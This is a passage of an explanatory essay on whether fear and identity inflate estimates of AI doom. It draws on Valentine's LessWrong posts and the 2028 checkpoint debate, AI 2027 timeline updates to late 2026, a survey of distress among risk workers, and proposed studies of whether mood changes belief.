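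Another reader described friends who competed over how worried they were about AI. Each time a new model came out, they proclaimed the end of the world, and being more worried implied being smarter and better at spotting threats to the group. They tried to outdo each other until someone made an absurd claim, such as that the world would end next month, and over time even claims like that seemed less absurd. Ruby had a similar fear about the word "doomer", but worried that friends would make it awkward to change a p(doom), whereas these friends rewarded each other for having a higher one. This is one person's impression of their own circle, but if it is accurate, a p(doom) can rise in such a group without anyone learning anything new about AI.

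One commenter, who described themselves as socially isolated, recognised the game but did not want to leave it. They found it fun and said it made them more motivated and confident, though they thought it was bad for others.

### Whether a frightened person can be right

A forecast with such origins can still be right. A hypochondriac may find a lump only because they check themselves every day out of fear, and the lump may still be cancer. Only evidence about AI can settle whether Ben's forecast is right, just as only a doctor's examination can settle whether the lump is cancer.

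The origin of his belief does affect how much others should learn from it. Suppose a housemate starts with a p(doom) of 50% and raises it to 80% only because Ben, who knows the subject well, is so sure. That makes sense if Ben's certainty is four times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. If the housemate then discovers that Ben's fear would have made him just as certain in either world, Ben's certainty is no evidence, and the housemate should go back to 50%. Dropping to 5% would be a mistake, because Ben's fear isn't evidence that AI is safe.

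It can also be hard to tell whether people's views on AI come from fear. One commenter found it suspicious that the people most scared of advanced AI were also those most scared of not developing it. Another doubted that this was true, but said there could be an innocent explanation even if it was. During the Second World War, the people who thought it vital to build nuclear weapons first may have been roughly the same people who thought the weapons terribly dangerous, because both opinions follow from expecting the weapons to be very powerful. Someone who expects AI to be very powerful could have both fears for the same reason.

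If Ben suspects that fear has shaped his estimate, he has good reason to recheck it. He may have spent his nights reading arguments for doom and hardly any replies, so he could go through the best replies in the daytime with someone who has no stake in his answer. He might well end up with the same estimate. In a separate discussion, another person who feared that their worry about AI was a kind of group mental illness found that the worry made more sense to them the calmer and more grounded they were. That feeling isn't evidence about AI either, but it suggests that a person can stop panicking without changing their forecast.

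## Testing the claim: the 2028 checkpoint and evidence on distress

The argument over "Here's the exit" rested almost entirely on what people noticed about themselves and their friends. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in mid-2025, Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people on LessWrong should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. He wasn't asking anyone to drop that focus yet, and he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

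### A more tentative diagnosis

Valentine was less certain than he had been in 2022. He asked readers to suppose that many very smart people carry a pain from infancy, such as not being held, from before they had words or a sense of time. They couldn't recognise it as a memory, so the world itself would look horrifying to them. When others agreed with their descriptions of the horror, they would feel a little heard, but nobody would be comforting the infant, so they would have to "cry" louder. Valentine said he didn't know whether this was happening on LessWrong, and he added in the comments that he cared little about trauma in particular. He suspected more broadly that frightening predictions spread because they are frightening. He guessed that the doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated", and thought there was almost no chance that AI risk was all projection.

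Commenters suggested other explanations. Nate Showell thought that many people use pessimism to avoid everyday problems. If the world is about to end, overdue bills and dirty dishes hardly matter, and people can ignore them while feeling brave for facing the apocalypse. Another commenter blamed loneliness. People who work on something that few others care about miss having a shared purpose, and worrying together about short timelines gives them some of it. This explanation is closer to Graham's idea of identity than to trauma, because these people would lose company by changing their minds.

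These explanations make different predictions about Ben, the AI safety worker with a p(doom) of 80%. If Showell is right about him, he should be most preoccupied with doom in the week his tax return is due. If loneliness is the cause, making friends outside the field should ease his preoccupation, whether or not he files the return.

Valentine also criticised what he saw as the community's strategy for about two decades: frightening people into giving money, doing research or frightening others. He thought this made sense in a burning house, where everyone can act at once. But he compared AI risk to a house sinking into quicksand over decades, where frightened people end up exhausted and no safer. He thought the prolonged fear had led people to deceive others about the purpose of some projects, and to call outsiders "NPCs", after the computer-controlled characters in games. When a commenter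 asked for prominent examples of that term, Valentine said his impression came from conversations and Twitter, and that he had come across it most often about a decade earlier.

Valentine wanted people to aim for a good future as well as trying to avoid a bad one. A parent taking a toxic marker from a toddler does better to offer a colourful whisk than just to say no. When Valentine joined the community in 2011, its members hoped to make humanity saner and spread into space, and he thought nothing had replaced that hope. Several people who disagreed with the rest of his post agreed with him on this point.

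### The trouble with 2028

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. An uneventful start to 2028 would therefore fit about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Valentine said he hadn't known that. He had been thinking of *AI 2027*, a scenario that went viral that spring, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to it explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

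Suppose Ben thinks a tenth of the risk of doom falls before January 2028. Out of every 100 possible futures, he expects doom in 80, and early doom in 8 of those. If he reaches the date safely, he can rule out those 8, which leaves doom in 72 of 92, or about 78%. Even if he had expected half of the doom by then, his estimate would fall only to 67%. He might learn other things by 2028 that should change his estimate more, but being alive isn't strong evidence against a danger he mostly expected later.

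Another commenter thought the timing was backwards because people should rest now and work harder as the danger gets closer. Valentine agreed, but said he hadn't thought resting now was a real option. He had hoped that people who wouldn't accept his diagnosis in 2025 might at least agree on when to look at it again. By the end of the discussion, he concluded that such a date was much harder to find than he had assumed.

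### The checkpoint in December 2026

For a while, AI progress seemed to be falling behind the AI 2027 scenario. In the comments on Valentine's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028. He said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, which had been "really nice, psychologically". In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

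By then the forecasts had begun to move the other way. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

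Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, they calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

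The situation in December 2026 is already unlike mid-2025, and it would take an abrupt halt for January 2028 to feel "basically" the same. But Valentine also worded his condition differently, writing that people should reconsider if by 2028 they had seen more "increasing direness" than "actual manifest doom". He expected the outlook to keep getting worse, like a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which the pitch seems to rise forever. The November update fits that expectation rather well, because its authors are more alarmed than before and the catastrophe hasn't happened.

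The forecasts differ somewhat from a Shepard tone, though, because the feared event is getting closer instead of staying about the same distance away. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in nearly four years, and in April he expected it in a little over two. Since AI that replaces the best researchers should also be able to replace programmers, the November forecast implies it is now about a year away or less. The new date could still be wrong, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the forecasters changed the date mainly because of an estimate of how fast research is going, which is a better reason than reacting to one another's fear.

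The update also weakens Valentine's comparison with quicksand. He told one commenter that if people were pretty confident of AI doom within the next year, frightening others might make a lot of sense. Lifland and colleagues are predicting what AI will be able to do, not doom, but they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

### Why the date can't settle the question

If AI causes a catastrophe in 2027, Ben would have been right about the danger, but he could still have spent years thinking about it to escape the tightness in his chest. If progress stalls and January 2028 is uneventful, Ana, the accountant who also puts p(doom) at 80% and sleeps soundly, would have as much reason as Ben to revise her timelines. Either of them might have been wrong because of bad data or a shortage of chips.

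Valentine knew that a quiet 2028 would be ambiguous, because the people who wrote the scenario could say their warning had changed the outcome. He also agreed that waiting to see whether forecasts keep coming out too early would be a slow and noisy way to detect a bias. But he was suspicious of any claim that nobody could check for a decade, which reminded him of astrology.

One commenter argued that nobody had to wait until 2028, because people already show what drives them by what they pay attention to. The commenter considered timelines more gripping than useful, and thought the reverse was true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. A community obsessed with timelines would therefore fit Valentine's account, and one absorbed in interpretability would not. The commenter guessed that most people involved in AI safety belonged to an emotional cluster, and that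 Valentine was basically wrong about a smaller group.

This is a better idea than the checkpoint, but it depends on agreement about how useful each topic is. Habryka thought it made sense to concentrate on short timelines because those are the futures in which people have to act now. Another commenter replied that even if short forecasts deserve extra attention, they are unlikely to get the right amount when they spread through excitement.

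### A survey of people who do the work

Greater distress among people with a high p(doom) would at least be consistent with Valentine's account. Some data on distress come from a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He discussed it in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on pressing global problems. The respondents worked on AI and other existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, as well as on animal welfare and other causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026), the podcast's host, gives the total as approximately 80 in a written summary of the episode. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

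The median respondent picked six psychological problems from a list. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59% and guilt at 56%. Anxiety or worry affected 54%, and hopelessness or depression 29%. Among respondents, 52% said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg said very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

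Fewer than a third of the respondents felt hopeless, though one might expect hopelessness in people who think everyone is about to die. Far more had trouble switching off, which is common in demanding jobs.

The figures are rough. People chose whether to take part, and struggling may have made them keener to answer or too tired to do so. Even with a random sample of 80, the margin of error on the 54% for anxiety would be about 11 percentage points. The percentages also combine people who work on AI with people who work on factory farming. As Greenberg describes them, the questions covered people's problems, how bad they were and what helped. They didn't cover people's p(doom) or how far a belief had become part of their identity, so the survey can't show whether Ben's kind of attachment makes people feel worse.

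In conversation, Rodriguez said these topics were a little bit part of her identity, and wondered if that was why disagreeing with her family about them felt different from disagreeing about climate change. She also remembered a "high" when she first came to believe in existential risk. Greenberg thought this was common, because having special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world is very attractive. The high resembles Valentine's memory of everything feeling "epic", though neither Rodriguez nor Greenberg traced it to a hidden pain.

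Greenberg explains how fear persists with the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly, after checking the weather obsessively and cancelling if it looks doubtful. The friend never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe for someone who keeps checking. Greenberg thinks people who constantly read alarming AI news can get stuck in a similar way. If so, reading AI news at three in the morning could make Ben's fear worse even if he had a happy childhood.

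Some respondents said they became less anxious once they started working on the problem. Greenberg thinks it helps people to feel that they can do something worthwhile. Valentine might answer that the work helped by distracting them. One way to tell would be to ask them again after a two-week holiday, since a distraction should stop helping soon after they stop working.

### Doom or the job market

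A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that doom was needed to explain these results and compared them with figures for early-career academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In a study of 302 doctoral students, 42% often felt like imposters. The commenter suggested that AI safety may simply have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that people might prefer to blame the importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering.

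Someone else replied that academics are miserable because of low pay, too many PhDs and too few secure jobs. AI safety is well funded by comparison, so if its workers are just as distressed, the subject itself probably contributes. The first commenter pointed out that many people in AI safety live from one short fellowship to the next. Among 647 people who had completed certain fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. Some of these programmes last about three months, whereas postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time.

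The first commenter has the stronger argument, because job insecurity in AI safety does seem common enough to matter. But the comparison can't show how much it matters, because Greenberg's respondents ticked problems on a list, while some of the academic studies measured symptoms of clinical disorders. Similar percentages may therefore describe quite different levels of distress. The causes could also reinforce each other, since a rejected applicant who thinks the job might have helped save the world has more to be upset about than one who only wanted a salary.

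Researchers could separate the two by comparing people with the same p(doom) in permanent and temporary jobs. They could also compare Ben's colleagues with people like Ana, who expect doom but work on something else. Greenberg's team may already have the data for another comparison, with people who work on animal welfare. If those people find it just as hard to switch off, fear of AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

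### Keeping the forecast and changing the response

Several people have written about how to live with a high p(doom) without first deciding whether it is too high. Michelle Hutchinson thinks there is a real chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade or two, and she can't bear the idea that her son might not reach adulthood. In *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026), she describes a friend who compares this to walking over a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down the vertigo is overwhelming. Hutchinson worries that she will break if she looks down for too long. She wants to keep learning how likely the dangers are, but she lets herself look away from the sadness because she sees her duty as helping to improve the world, not feeling its grief.

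Ruby, who objected to the word "doomer", is far more pessimistic and takes nearly the opposite approach. Ruby guesses that humanity has perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky, and refuses to cope by avoiding the thought. Ruby advises letting painful feelings exist alongside good meals, music and time with family, without struggling to get rid of the feelings. Ruby also warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier, and that people may be tempted to raise their p(doom) for relief because certainty of doom can feel easier to bear than uncertainty. Valentine had worried about something similar, but Ruby describes the temptation while already holding a very high estimate, and responds by trying to keep that estimate accurate.

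A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described patterns among them, changing details to protect their privacy. One client had a therapist who treated her fear of AI as irrational, which only made her more anxious. Greenberg likewise warns that asking anxious people to weigh the evidence for a worry, as therapists often do, doesn't help someone who has already done so and still finds the danger real.

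The therapist also describes a man for whom AI safety had become part of his identity. He had a tattoo of a paperclip, after the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and he felt that his family didn't understand. Another client thought the arguments for extinction were solid but sometimes doubted them because eminent scientists dismissed people who believed them. Social pressure was lowering her p(doom), though discussions usually focus on groups that raise it. Altered cases like these can't show how common either problem is.

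### Testing whether mood changes belief

A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested measuring the distress that Valentine had only described. Researchers could give people a standard mood questionnaire and record their heart rates with smartwatches. They could check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of AI risk, or better after losing the belief. They could also test whether practices that improve believers' mental or physical health make them less likely to believe in the risk. Valentine loved the idea and offered to help design a study, though he said he was poorly suited to run one.

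Such a study would need a comparison group, because news about AI can change everyone's p(doom) in the meantime. Researchers could recruit 200 people, randomly assign half to start a course on sleep and anxiety immediately, and ask the rest to wait three months. The course shouldn't mention AI, or participants might guess which answer the researchers wanted. If the average p(doom) fell from 60% to 50% among those who took the course and from 60% to 58% among those who waited, the course would account for about 8 points.

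If people felt much better but kept the same p(doom), fear probably wasn't keeping their estimates high. If their estimates fell, mood would be affecting belief, but it still wouldn't be clear which estimate was more accurate, since calm people can be complacent. The study should also include people with low estimates. An investor who says 1% because the subject is too unpleasant to think about might give a higher number after learning to tolerate the thought.

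Valentine's 2022 claim that people can't meaningfully help until they are "sober" needs a different test, because it is about their work. Researchers could ask people in the field to record their state of mind each day, and later have reviewers judge their work without seeing those records. Comparing each person's frightened weeks with their calm ones would avoid confusing fear with lack of talent. Cause and effect would still be hard to separate, since a bad week of research can also frighten people.
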